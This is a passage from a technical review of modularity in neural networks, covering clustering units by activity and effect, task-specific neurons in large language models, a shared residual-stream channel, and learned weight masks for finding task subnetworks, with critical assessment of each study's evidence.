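| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Clusterability penalty | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Clusterability penalty | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Routing | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Routing | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

In the second layer, routing barely beat ordinary training, and the penalty produced the largest difference. Rossigneux objects that the penalized network divided the classes unevenly, with one block in the third layer responsible for 86 of the 100. Routing gave each block between 23 and 28 classes. The objection is fair, but the ordinary network's result also shows that a positive difference is easy to get. Silencing the block that responds most to a class tends to hurt that class more than others, whether or not the block has a distinct function.

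Rossigneux also trained networks with the same routing terms but left every block active. The blocks still specialized in different classes, but the networks worked poorly when only the chosen block was left on, because each block had learned to rely on the others. Specialization therefore doesn't make a block independent, and engineers who want to isolate one would have to test whether it works alone.

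## Grouping units by their activity and their effects

Most of the boundaries in the previous section came from the wiring, and they often didn't match the networks' functions. Researchers can also group units that do similar things, as Hod and colleagues did when they clustered the units of image classifiers by correlated activity. Lange and colleagues call units similar upstream if the same inputs drive them, and similar downstream if they have the same effects on the output. Two units in a digit classifier would be similar only upstream if both responded to a vertical stroke, but one raised the score for 1 and the other raised the score for 4. Two other units might respond to different shapes, a loop at the top and a loop at the bottom, and be similar only downstream because both raise the score for 8. Lange and colleagues asked whether the two definitions produce the same groups.

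### Four ways to compare two units

Two of their measures are upstream. Covariance records how closely the activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ of two units in the same layer rise and fall together over *K* images:

$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(a_i(x_k)-\bar a_i\big)\big(a_j(x_k)-\bar a_j\big)\right|$$

Input sensitivity compares what would change the two activations. The gradient $\nabla_x a_i$ lists how much unit *i* would respond to a small change in each pixel, and two units score high if their lists match:

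$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x a_i(x_k)\cdot\nabla_x a_j(x_k)\right|$$

The downstream measures look toward the output. Output sensitivity compares how a small change in each activation would shift the ten class scores *y*:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}\right|$$

The Hessian measure puts Lipson's test of localization into mathematics. It records how much the effect of unit *i* on the network's error *L* depends on unit *j*:

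$$S^{\text{hess}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a_i\,\partial a_j}\right|$$

All four measures sum over the images before taking the absolute value. If two units push the class scores the same way on half of the images and in opposite ways on the other half, their output-sensitivity score is therefore near zero, even though they interact on every image. Lange and colleagues also tried a normalized version of each measure, which brought the total to eight. They divided $S_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}$ so that a few highly active units couldn't dominate.

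To find clusters, Lange and colleagues treated the similarities as the edge weights of a graph, dropped each unit's similarity to itself, and searched for the division with the highest Newman's *Q*. They started from a spectral division and then reassigned units one at a time, sometimes accepting a slightly lower *Q* to escape a local maximum. The search rarely used more than six clusters for a layer of 64 units. The maximum *Q* is the layer's modularity score. The chance term in *Q* was designed for random connections between nodes, and they concede that it may not be the right baseline for similarity of function.

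### How far the groupings agree

They trained 270 small dense networks on handwritten digits, nine for each of 30 settings of dropout or weight penalties, and kept the 249 that reached 80 percent accuracy. They also analyzed 500 untrained networks. Before running the experiments, they made four predictions, all of which they later judged wrong to some degree: dropout would lower the modularity score, a penalty on squared weights would hardly affect it, an L1 penalty would raise it, and all the similarity measures would broadly agree.

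Dropout raised the score more than either penalty did, especially on the upstream measures. The number of clusters barely changed, so the increase came from a sharper contrast between clusters. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes the units in a cluster behave almost like copies of one another, perhaps so that when one drops out, another can supply the same information. This may explain why Filan and colleagues found that dropout made weight graphs easier to divide. If so, part of that clusterability comes from redundant units rather than from clusters with different functions.

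The more important result is that clusters from upstream measures had little in common with clusters from downstream measures, although different measures of the same kind usually produced clusters that matched well. Each comparison was within the same layer of the same network, so the difference must come from how similarity was defined. Training made upstream and downstream clusters only slightly more similar.

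The agreement among the downstream measures is less impressive than it looks. In a ReLU network, small changes in a hidden layer's activations change the class scores linearly, which gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a_i\,\partial a_j}=\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}\right)^{\!\top} H\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}\right)$$

where *H* describes how the error curves as the class scores change. Both downstream measures thus compare the same two lists of effects, and the Hessian only weights them differently. We should expect them to agree even in a network that has learned nothing, and much of the downstream agreement was indeed already present in the untrained networks. The agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training.

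These networks are tiny, and Lange and colleagues themselves doubt that digit recognition has a meaningful modular solution. But the distinction affects how we should interpret any cluster based on activity. We can learn what a group of units detects from what makes them respond together. Removing an ability requires finding units that affect the output together, and these may be a different group.

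### Neurons chosen by task in language models

An early study of language models, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhengyan Zhang and colleagues, 2023), used both kinds of evidence. It scored each neuron by how well its activations indicated that an input involved a particular function, and found that most neurons specialized mainly in one function. It then divided the neurons into "experts", like those of sparse expert architectures. Neurons with the same function tended to fall into the same experts, and perturbing the activations of such an expert affected that function more than others. The division into experts also settled early in training, before the functions of individual neurons did.

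Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and de Varda combined both kinds of evidence in a single score in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, the 2026 study whose language neurons were discussed earlier. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, on 46 tasks. Eight tasks concern language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine the physical world and nine other people's minds. The four domains correspond to four networks in the human brain, though the researchers note that many of the tasks have not been tested on people in a brain scanner.

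Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, "Ali lauded Wei in front of the class. How does Wei feel?" becomes a question about shame when "shamed" replaces "lauded". For every neuron in the dense part of each block, the researchers calculated

$$\text{score}_i=\big(a_i^{\text{original}}-a_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

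where *m* is how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative one. The first factor is upstream, since it is large only if the neuron responds to the difference between the prompts. The second is downstream and is large only if the neuron influences the answer. Their product approximates what activation patching would show for that neuron, without a separate run for each of more than a million neurons. (The method is called attribution patching.)

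For each task, they kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap of two sets as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. This overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. When they clustered the tasks into four groups by overlap, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

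If two tasks have neuron sets of equal size, an overlap of 12.9 percent means that they share about 23 percent of their neurons, so even within a domain more than three quarters of the selected neurons differ from task to task. The 3.0 percent overlap between domains means that tasks share about 6 percent. Sets picked at random from the whole model would overlap by about 0.05 percent, so the overlap between domains is roughly 60 times what chance would produce. Tasks share more neurons within a domain than across domains, but the study doesn't identify one fixed set of neurons for physics and another for arithmetic.

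The separation also depends on how many neurons are selected. The most influential neurons are specialized, but many weaker ones aren't. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them for the top 0.05 percent of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5 percent. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because large sets drawn from the same pool have to overlap. But ablation showed the same trend in one of the Qwen models, where damage to tasks in the same domain fell from about 13 times to 2.6 times the damage to other tasks as more neurons were selected.

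Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary and format. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. To check whether the method would find domains in any network, the researchers applied it to GPT-2, a small older model that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. The method separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so it does not find every domain in any network. However, GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts in a reasoning pair, so this test reveals little about how shared wording affects a model that distinguishes the prompts. Controls that measure wording directly are more useful. Grouping the tasks by prompt similarity, measured with a sentence-embedding model, recovered the domains with a score of only 0.39. Domain still predicted overlap after the researchers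 controlled for that similarity, although the effect was much weaker than when they controlled for cruder measures of wording. Wording probably explains some but not all of the pattern.

### What ablating the task neurons damaged

For the ablations, Han and colleagues selected neurons using one task and tested the model on another. They replaced the neurons' activations with those from the alternative version of the test question, which has a different answer, rather than silencing the neurons. Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The drop within the domain was largest for formal reasoning neurons (32.0 points, against 3.0 in other domains). It was 16.0 points for physical reasoning neurons, against 4.1 in other domains, and 7.9 points for social reasoning neurons, against 2.0, though the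 difference for social reasoning wasn't statistically significant.

Values from the alternative question don't merely withhold information. They push the model toward a wrong answer. The researchers repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with average activations and with zeros. Each cell below gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains:

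| Source of the neurons | Alternative question's values | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The damage is selective in every column, which is good evidence that these neurons specialize. But the model keeps most of its ability when they carry no information. Replacing the formal reasoning neurons' values with averages lowers scores on other formal tasks by 8 points instead of 33. Misleading values in this small set of neurons therefore do far more harm in a domain than removing their information does, which suggests that other neurons carry much of the same information. Selecting more neurons does more damage, but the damage is less selective.

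Han and colleagues illustrated a double dissociation by zeroing the top 5 percent of neurons for either language or physical reasoning in the same Qwen model, then asking it how heat ages a rubber band. Without its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made errors in grammar and word form, while without its physical reasoning neurons, it wrote correct English but got the physics wrong. This example is one question put to one model, so the tables are stronger evidence.

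Neurons for all four domains are most common in the same middle and late layers, though language neurons also appear in early ones. The researchers didn't measure how strongly neurons for the same domain connect to one another. They suggest that neurons specialize because this keeps different computations from interfering with each other, both while the model processes a text and while it learns, but they didn't test this explanation.

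### Clusters in the residual stream

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, clustered units by their activity on ordinary text, whereas Han and colleagues started from chosen tasks. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and OLMo 3 7B. OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from different stages of training, so Fernando and Guitchounts could compare the finished model with a checkpoint from a third of the way through training and with an untrained model of the same architecture.

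The paper uses the coordinates of the residual stream as its units, rather than neurons. It records each coordinate at the last word of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, calculates the correlation between every pair, and links each unit to the 20 others with which it correlates most strongly, positively or negatively. The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into clusters, which the paper calls communities, with between 6 and 87 per layer.

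The untrained network also had clusters. Fernando and Guitchounts calculated each block's Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each coordinate entering the block alters each coordinate leaving it. In all 32 layers of the untrained network, the clusters accounted for more of this table than random groups of the same sizes did, and the margin was larger than in any trained model. Finding clusters in activity is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything, even if the clusters help predict how signals spread. Fernando and Guitchounts recommend that such studies always include an untrained network, for much the same reason that Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with shuffled copies.

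Training did change the units at the boundaries between clusters. If $k_{ic}$ is the total weight of unit *i*'s links to cluster *c*, and $k_i$ the total weight of all its links, then

$$p_i=1-\sum_c\left(\frac{k_{ic}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

is zero for a unit whose links all lead to one cluster and rises as they spread over several. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the tenth of units with the highest values with the tenth with the lowest. In untrained OLMo, the next block amplified both groups about equally. In the finished model, it amplified boundary units more in 24 of 32 layers. Gemma showed the same effect in only 4 of its 42 layers and the opposite in 13.

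The size of this result depends heavily on the clustering algorithm. These are the numbers of layers, out of 32, in which boundary units were significantly more amplified:

| Algorithm | OLMo untrained | OLMo partly trained | OLMo finished | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMap | 0 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Leiden, coarser setting | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Leiden, finer setting | 0 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Leiden with the CPM score (main method) | 0 | 14 | 24 | 16 |

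Fernando and Guitchounts chose the last method as their main one because its clusters were the most stable, and they interpreted the pattern's shape, though not its size, as independent of the algorithm. That is fair for OLMo, where every row starts at zero and rises with training. But with InfoMap, the effect appears in fewer layers of OLMo than with any other method, and in nearly as many layers of Llama as with the main method. With only the coarser Leiden setting, researchers would have concluded that Llama barely shows the effect. The difference between the groups is also modest, with a median of a quarter of a standard deviation in the finished OLMo model under the main method.

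The method's clusters of residual-stream coordinates may not be the natural parts of the computation, because of the rotation problem. The Jacobians also cover each word in isolation, so they leave out everything that attention heads bring in from the rest of the text. Fernando and Guitchounts didn't ablate the clusters or test what they do, so this report calls them clusters rather than modules.

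### A shared channel

Specialized groups would be of limited use to a model that couldn't combine their results. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight, and whatever does the second step needs the result of the first. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models pass such intermediate results through a common format. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, according to which many specialized processors work in parallel and share a small amount of information through a workspace they can all access.

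Their method, the Jacobian lens, is a downstream one. For each layer ℓ they calculate how a small change in the residual stream *h* at position *t* would alter the final layer's residual stream at that position or a later one, *t′*, and average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying this by the matrix that converts the final residual stream into word scores gives one direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word at some point. Only about 25 of these directions are active at a time. The J-space, the paper's name for the combinations of a few of these directions, never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance in activations.

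In the spider example, the direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced this direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps redirected Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 70 percent of 50 two-step questions.

Since they had chosen these directions for their effect on words, they also tested whether the rest of the activation mattered as much. They built representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens and split each into its J-space part, typically 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they held the J-space fixed, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6 percent of trials, so most of the remainder's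 influence also passed through the J-space.

One experiment tested whether different computations read the same format by swapping "France" for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. All the answers changed to match. Across 16 such functions, with countries, months, animals and numbers as inputs, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Many computations therefore share the channel, but the lens captures it unevenly.

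Much of the model's work doesn't depend on it. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, the model called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A broader test removed the ten most active directions at each position over a range of layers. The model could still judge whether sentences were grammatical, classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero at the strongest setting. The swap is better evidence than the removal test because it predictably changed some uses of a fact and left others alone, without making the model worse at anything, whereas the removal results might only show that harder tasks are more fragile.

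These findings are consistent with the specialized neurons that Han and colleagues found. Their study describes neurons in the dense parts of each block, which compute, while this one describes directions in the residual stream, which carry the results. A model can therefore have separate groups of neurons that all read and write in one format. Some details of the two studies also agree. Language neurons are the only ones common in early layers, where the J-space has almost no coherent content. The model can still judge grammar without the J-space, as expected if language neurons work mostly outside it. The reasoning neurons cluster at depths where the J-space is active.

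But that is an inference across different models, and nobody has shown that the channel connects these groups. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of encapsulated modules outside the J-space, though the theory that inspired their work assumes them. The lens also works on models with public weights, so researchers could check whether the physical reasoning neurons of a model like Qwen2.5-32B respond to J-space directions, and whether blocking those directions has the same effect as ablating the neurons.

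A common channel also makes functional groups less likely to appear as separate parts of a weight graph. Gurnee and colleagues found that J-space directions match the input weights of later components more broadly than other directions do. If many groups connect strongly to the same few directions, an algorithm that cuts weak connections has no obvious place to separate them, however specialized each group is.

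The channel lets safety researchers read an intermediate result such as "spider" without first finding the neurons that produced it, but those neurons are harder to isolate because there is no narrow boundary around them. The reading is also incomplete, because a practiced computation can run without leaving any trace in the channel. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke each line at about the right column, so it must have kept track of the length. Yet no numbers appeared in the J-space until the researchers asked a question that required the count.

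## Finding the weights that a task needs with learned masks

Sorting neurons into groups can miss a separation between functions, because two functions can use the same neurons through different weights. Suppose two neurons each connect to the same two neurons in the next layer. One function may need only the two weights that run straight across, while another needs only the two that cross over. Both functions then use all four neurons but share no weights.

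Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore looked for functions in individual weights. They compare units to wires that carry signals, and say that the weights do the computing. One of their examples is the LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates control what it keeps from one time step to the next. Either the current input or the network's earlier state can operate a gate, but the two reach the gate's units through different weights.

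The method starts from a trained network and keeps its weights frozen. The researchers choose a task, such as addition, and learn which weights they can delete while the network still does that task. The remaining weights are the subnetwork for the task.

### How to learn a mask

A weight mask contains a one for every weight to keep and a zero for every weight to remove. There are too many masks to try them all, since even 100 weights have about 10³⁰ possible masks. Ordinary training can't find a mask directly either, because it works by small adjustments and each entry in the mask must be exactly one or zero.

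Csordás and colleagues get around this by learning probabilities. Each weight *i* receives a number $l_i$, called a logit, and the probability of keeping the weight is

$$\sigma(l_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

Every logit starts at about 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9. At each training step, the program draws two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 for each weight and calculates

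$$s_i=\sigma\left(\frac{l_i-\log(\log U_1/\log U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

This is a Gumbel-sigmoid sample, which lies between 0 and 1 and exceeds 0.5 with probability $\sigma(l_i)$. The temperature τ, which the researchers set to 1, affects how close the samples come to 0 or 1 but not that probability.

The program then rounds the sample to zero or one:

$$b_i=\big[\mathbb{1}_{s_i>0.5}-s_i\big]_{\text{stop}}+s_i$$

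The first term in the bracket is 1 if $s_i$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The two copies of $s_i$ cancel, so $b_i$ equals this first term and is always 0 or 1. "Stop" means that the program treats the bracket as a constant when calculating how to adjust the logits, so it adjusts them as if no rounding had happened. This approximation is called a straight-through gradient. The network runs with $w_i b_i$ in place of each weight $w_i$. Rounding matters because intermediate mask values could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes.

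Training minimizes the error on the chosen task plus a penalty, $\alpha\sum_i l_i$. The penalty pushes all the logits down, so a weight is kept only if removing it would raise the error enough to push its logit back up. After training, the researchers keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5. By then most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

The result depends on α. If α is too low, the mask keeps weights that the task doesn't need, and two tasks can seem to share more weights than they do. If it is too high, the mask removes weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues choose α by training a mask on everything the network can do. They raise α until accuracy starts to fall, then lower it slightly.

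### Specialization and reuse

They test for two properties. A network has specialization if it uses different weights for different functions, and reuse if it uses the same weights whenever it needs the same function. Both are matters of degree. A network that calculates *a* × *b* and (*c* + *d*) × *e* would show reuse if one multiplier did the multiplication in both expressions. Such a network should learn faster, because every multiplication would train the same weights, and it should handle a wider range of numbers in each expression. Without reuse, a researcher who examines one multiplier has not examined all the multiplication in the network.

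If *A* and *B* are the sets of weights that two masks keep, two measures describe their overlap:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\qquad\qquad \text{IoMin}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the same overlap by the size of the smaller mask. For example, if one mask keeps 100 weights and the other keeps 380, with 60 in common, the IoU is 60/420, or 0.14, and the IoMin is 60/100, or 0.6. If the larger mask contained all 100 weights of the smaller one, the IoMin would be 1 but the IoU only 0.26. A low IoU can therefore simply mean that one task needs many more weights than the other.

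Nobody knows how much overlap to expect from a modular network, so Csordás and colleagues rely more on accuracy. They invert a mask, which removes exactly the weights it had kept, and test what the network can still do.

### Addition and multiplication

To test specialization, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers from 0 to 99 and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and two extra inputs specified which operation to perform. One network was an LSTM. The other was a dense feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output. It had 2,000 units in each layer.

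The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the input and output layers and less in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks have some tendency to specialize. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the IoU couldn't have exceeded 0.26 even if multiplication had used every weight that addition used.

With only the addition mask applied, both networks added perfectly and almost never multiplied correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a mask trained only on addition has no reason to preserve multiplication. The feedforward network simply added even when the input asked it to multiply, while the LSTM tended to give answers that were neither the sum nor the product. Inverting the masks is a harder test. These are the percentages of correct answers afterward, where guessing would give about 1 percent:

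| Network | Weights removed | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition's | 13 | 69 |
| Feedforward | Multiplication's | 20 | 17 |
| LSTM | Addition's | 2 | 6 |
| LSTM | Multiplication's | 1 | 2 |

Only the first row looks like evidence of separate functions, and none of the results is a double dissociation. In the LSTM, removing the weights for either operation destroys both. Csordás and colleagues had expected inverted masks to perform badly, because the operations share many weights in the input and output layers and removing a shared weight can damage both. Inverting the masks in the hidden layers alone would have been more informative. The experiment supports partial specialization in the feedforward network and hardly any in the LSTM.

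### Two additions in one network

The test of reuse instead uses one function with separate inputs and outputs. A network receives four numbers and calculates *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, again keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The numbers in both pairs come from the same range, so a single adder could calculate both sums.

A feedforward network that has to calculate *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* at once needs two adders, because each unit holds only one number during a pass. Finding two adders in such a network would reveal nothing about whether it tends to reuse an adder when it can. Csordás and colleagues therefore gave the feedforward network one pair at a time, with zeros in place of the other.

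An LSTM applies the same weights at every time step, so it could in principle use the same adder for one sum and then the other. In one version, the LSTM received all four numbers for six steps and could compute the sums in any order or at the same time. In a second, "forced" version, it received one pair for three steps and then the other pair for three.

The masks for the two sums had little overlap in any of the networks. Some separation was inevitable, because the pairs have their own input and output units and so can't share weights in the first and last layers. The researchers therefore inverted the masks in two ways. They first inverted them in every layer. They then inverted them only in the hidden layers and gave the input and output layers a mask trained on both sums together. These are the percentages of correct answers:

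| Network | Weights removed | All layers: first sum | All layers: second sum | Hidden layers: first sum | Hidden layers: second sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | First sum's | 20 | 94 | 7 | 62 |
| Feedforward | Second sum's | 92 | 21 | 63 | 8 |
| LSTM | First sum's | 2 | 100 | 16 | 97 |
| LSTM | Second sum's | 99 | 2 | 99 | 16 |
| LSTM, forced | First sum's | 4 | 96 | 25 | 94 |
| LSTM, forced | Second sum's | 99 | 3 | 76 | 42 |

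Removing the weights for the first sum leaves accuracy on the second at 94 percent in the feedforward network and 100 percent in the LSTM, so the networks seem to have learned addition twice. After losing the hidden weights for one sum, the LSTM still calculates the other almost perfectly. The feedforward network's accuracy on the remaining sum drops to about 62 percent, so its two adders are less independent.

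Csordás and colleagues tested whether the masking procedure can detect shared weights when they exist. They took a trained feedforward network and copied the input and output weights of one pair of numbers over those of the other, so the hidden layers received identical signals from both pairs. Masks trained separately for the two sums then overlapped almost perfectly in the hidden layers, which shows that the method can detect sharing. The result also rules out the possibility that the network contains many interchangeable adders and each mask picks one at random, because in that case the masks would have differed here too.

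The two arithmetic experiments suggest that overlap depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on what the network computes. The network shared weights between different operations when they used the same inputs and outputs, but hardly shared any between identical operations that used separate ones. Csordás and colleagues say in their slides for a 2021 conference that modules "tend to resist sharing".

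### New tasks and new combinations

Reuse should help most when a network learns a second task that resembles the first. In permuted MNIST, each task is to recognize handwritten digits after one fixed scrambling of the pixels. A network that has learned one scrambling needs only a new first layer to undo the next, and can keep its later layers. Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network on 11 scramblings in turn. After each task, they froze the weights that task used and reinitialized the rest, but they always reinitialized the whole first layer. In this experiment they trained the weights and masks together.

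While free weights were available, later tasks took less than 20 percent of their later-layer weights from earlier tasks. Sharing rose only when a layer ran out of free weights. When the researchers started the masks with a strong preference for old weights (a probability of 0.88, against 0.27 for new ones), the later layers shared much more.

They also studied SCAN, a dataset of commands that a network must translate into actions. For instance, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. One version tests whether a network can combine familiar parts in new ways. The training examples include "jump" alone and other commands in combinations, such as "walk twice", but "jump" appears in combinations only in the test. Networks usually do badly on this test. They may have learned the general rule for "twice" without learning that "jump" is the kind of word it applies to, or they may never have learned a general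 rule.

To separate these explanations, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on examples of every kind, so both handled the combinations with "jump". They then froze the weights and trained a mask using only the restricted training examples. A network with general rules should need the weights for both "jump" and "twice" on those examples, so the mask should keep them. But the masked networks did badly on the withheld combinations. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half the output-layer weights for JUMP. The researchers conclude that the networks rely on weights for particular combinations and recognize patterns instead of applying reusable rules.

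They found a similar drop in transformers trained on five kinds of problem from the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level questions. The problems were addition and subtraction, linear equations, differentiation, sorting, and collecting the terms of polynomials. Masks trained on easy problems did worse on hard ones, though the same rules apply to both. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret, because the hard sets contain some easy problems.

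Neither experiment shows that general rules are absent. The penalty rewards the smallest subnetwork that works on the examples given, and producing JUMP for a one-word command takes fewer weights than producing it anywhere in a sequence. A mask could therefore remove parts of a general rule that the examples don't use. Longer numbers or equations may similarly need additional weights to carry out the same rule. The masked networks also did significantly better on SCAN's withheld combinations than networks trained only on the restricted examples, so they kept some general ability. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, object that the study did not include a search for a subnetwork for a specific operation such as "repeat", and report finding such subnetworks in other tasks.

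### Weights for a single class

Hod and colleagues found that the clusters they tested in image classifiers hardly favored any class. Csordás and colleagues got a different result with masks in networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They trained one mask on all the classes and ten more that each left out one class. They kept the output connections for the missing class so that any effect would come from the layers that detect features.

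In a small convolutional network trained with dropout, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percent, while the other classes lost little. The drops were smaller in a version trained without dropout. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, the drop approached 100 percent. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the small network mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which often have a similar blue background. It also confused cats with dogs, and trucks with cars.

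The difference from Hod and colleagues' results may come from using weights instead of neurons, or from starting with a class instead of a cluster. But the masks may also exaggerate how specific the weights are. When training includes no airplanes, any probability the network gives to "airplane" counts as an error. The mask can reduce this error by removing weights that raise this probability, even if they also help a little with other classes, so the removed weights aren't necessarily ones that only airplanes need. Inverting a mask trained on airplanes alone would avoid this problem.

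### Why sharing may be hard to learn

Csordás and colleagues think the obstacle is routing, or getting data to the right place. A shared adder has to receive *a* and *b* in the same format as *c* and *d*, then send each result to the correct output. Networks with built-in modules often have a separate mechanism for this. In an ordinary dense network, the same weights move and transform the data, so the two pairs tend to reach the hidden layers in different formats. Learning a second adder may be easier than learning to convert the second pair to the first adder's format.

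The experiment with copied input weights supports part of this account. When both pairs arrived in the same format, one set of hidden weights served both, so a shared solution exists that ordinary training doesn't find. That doesn't prove that such a solution is hard to learn. The feedforward network had more than 12 million weights for 10,000 possible sums in each pair, and it may not have shared them simply because nothing in its training rewarded using fewer weights. The permuted MNIST result also supports this explanation, because the later layers shared much more once the masks were initialized to favor old weights. Csordás and colleagues note that networks too small for their task tend to share more.

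They doubt that attention heads solve the problem in transformers. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so one multiplier could handle both products in *a* × *b* + *c* × *d*. But in *a* × *b* × *c*, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights. Within one pass, a transformer can't reuse weights for steps that depend on each other, however well it has learned to route data. The same limit would apply to a search process that has to repeat a step several times.

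### Masks that work on untrained networks

A successful mask doesn't prove that the full network uses the subnetwork the mask isolates. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) learned masks for networks with random, untrained weights. Much like the later method, theirs learned a probability of keeping each weight. The masked networks reached 95.3 percent accuracy on handwritten digits and 65.4 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 percent on both. When the researchers replaced the random weights with constants of the same sign and rescaled them during training, the best results rose to 98.0 and 76.5 percent. Ordinary training of the weights gave 97.7 and 78.3 percent. The random networks couldn't recognize digits before masking, so the ability came from choosing the masks, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a kind of training.

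In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) used one random network to classify up to 2,500 scrambled versions of MNIST, with a different mask for each. Some of the masks must have shared weights, unless they kept fewer than one weight in 2,500 on average. The weights were never trained, so they had no function to reuse. Overlap between masks is therefore not enough to show reuse, just as a lack of overlap is not enough to show that a network keeps two functions apart.

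Csordás and colleagues offer three replies. First, trained networks contain subnetworks already tuned to the task, so other subnetworks that solve it differently are less likely. Second, their masks are trained on part of the original training data, so the best strategy is to select what the network already does. Third, Zhou and colleagues' masks worked less well on harder tasks.

The second reply is the most convincing. The first is doubtful because *Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) had already used masks to adapt a network trained on ImageNet to new classification tasks, including some very different from the original. The third has an exception, because *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that a masked random network matched a trained dense one. *Masked Random Noise for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* (2024) concludes more generally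 that masking a random network can be as effective as training its weights.

### Controls for created solutions

To test the objection, Csordás and colleagues applied masks to only about half of a network's layers. If a mask had created a new computation, the masked layers would have passed signals in an unfamiliar form to the unmasked ones, and accuracy should have collapsed. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a large feedforward network on the double-addition task, with the early layers masked. The researchers suggest that this network combined several alternative paths and the mask cut some of them in half. A smaller version behaved like the other networks. The control therefore generally works well, but it is weakest for a network much like the one that produced the double-addition result.

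In small CIFAR-10 networks without dropout, two masks trained for the same pair of classes had an average IoU of 93 percent, so the procedure finds nearly the same weights each time. However, it could consistently find weights that the intact network doesn't rely on.

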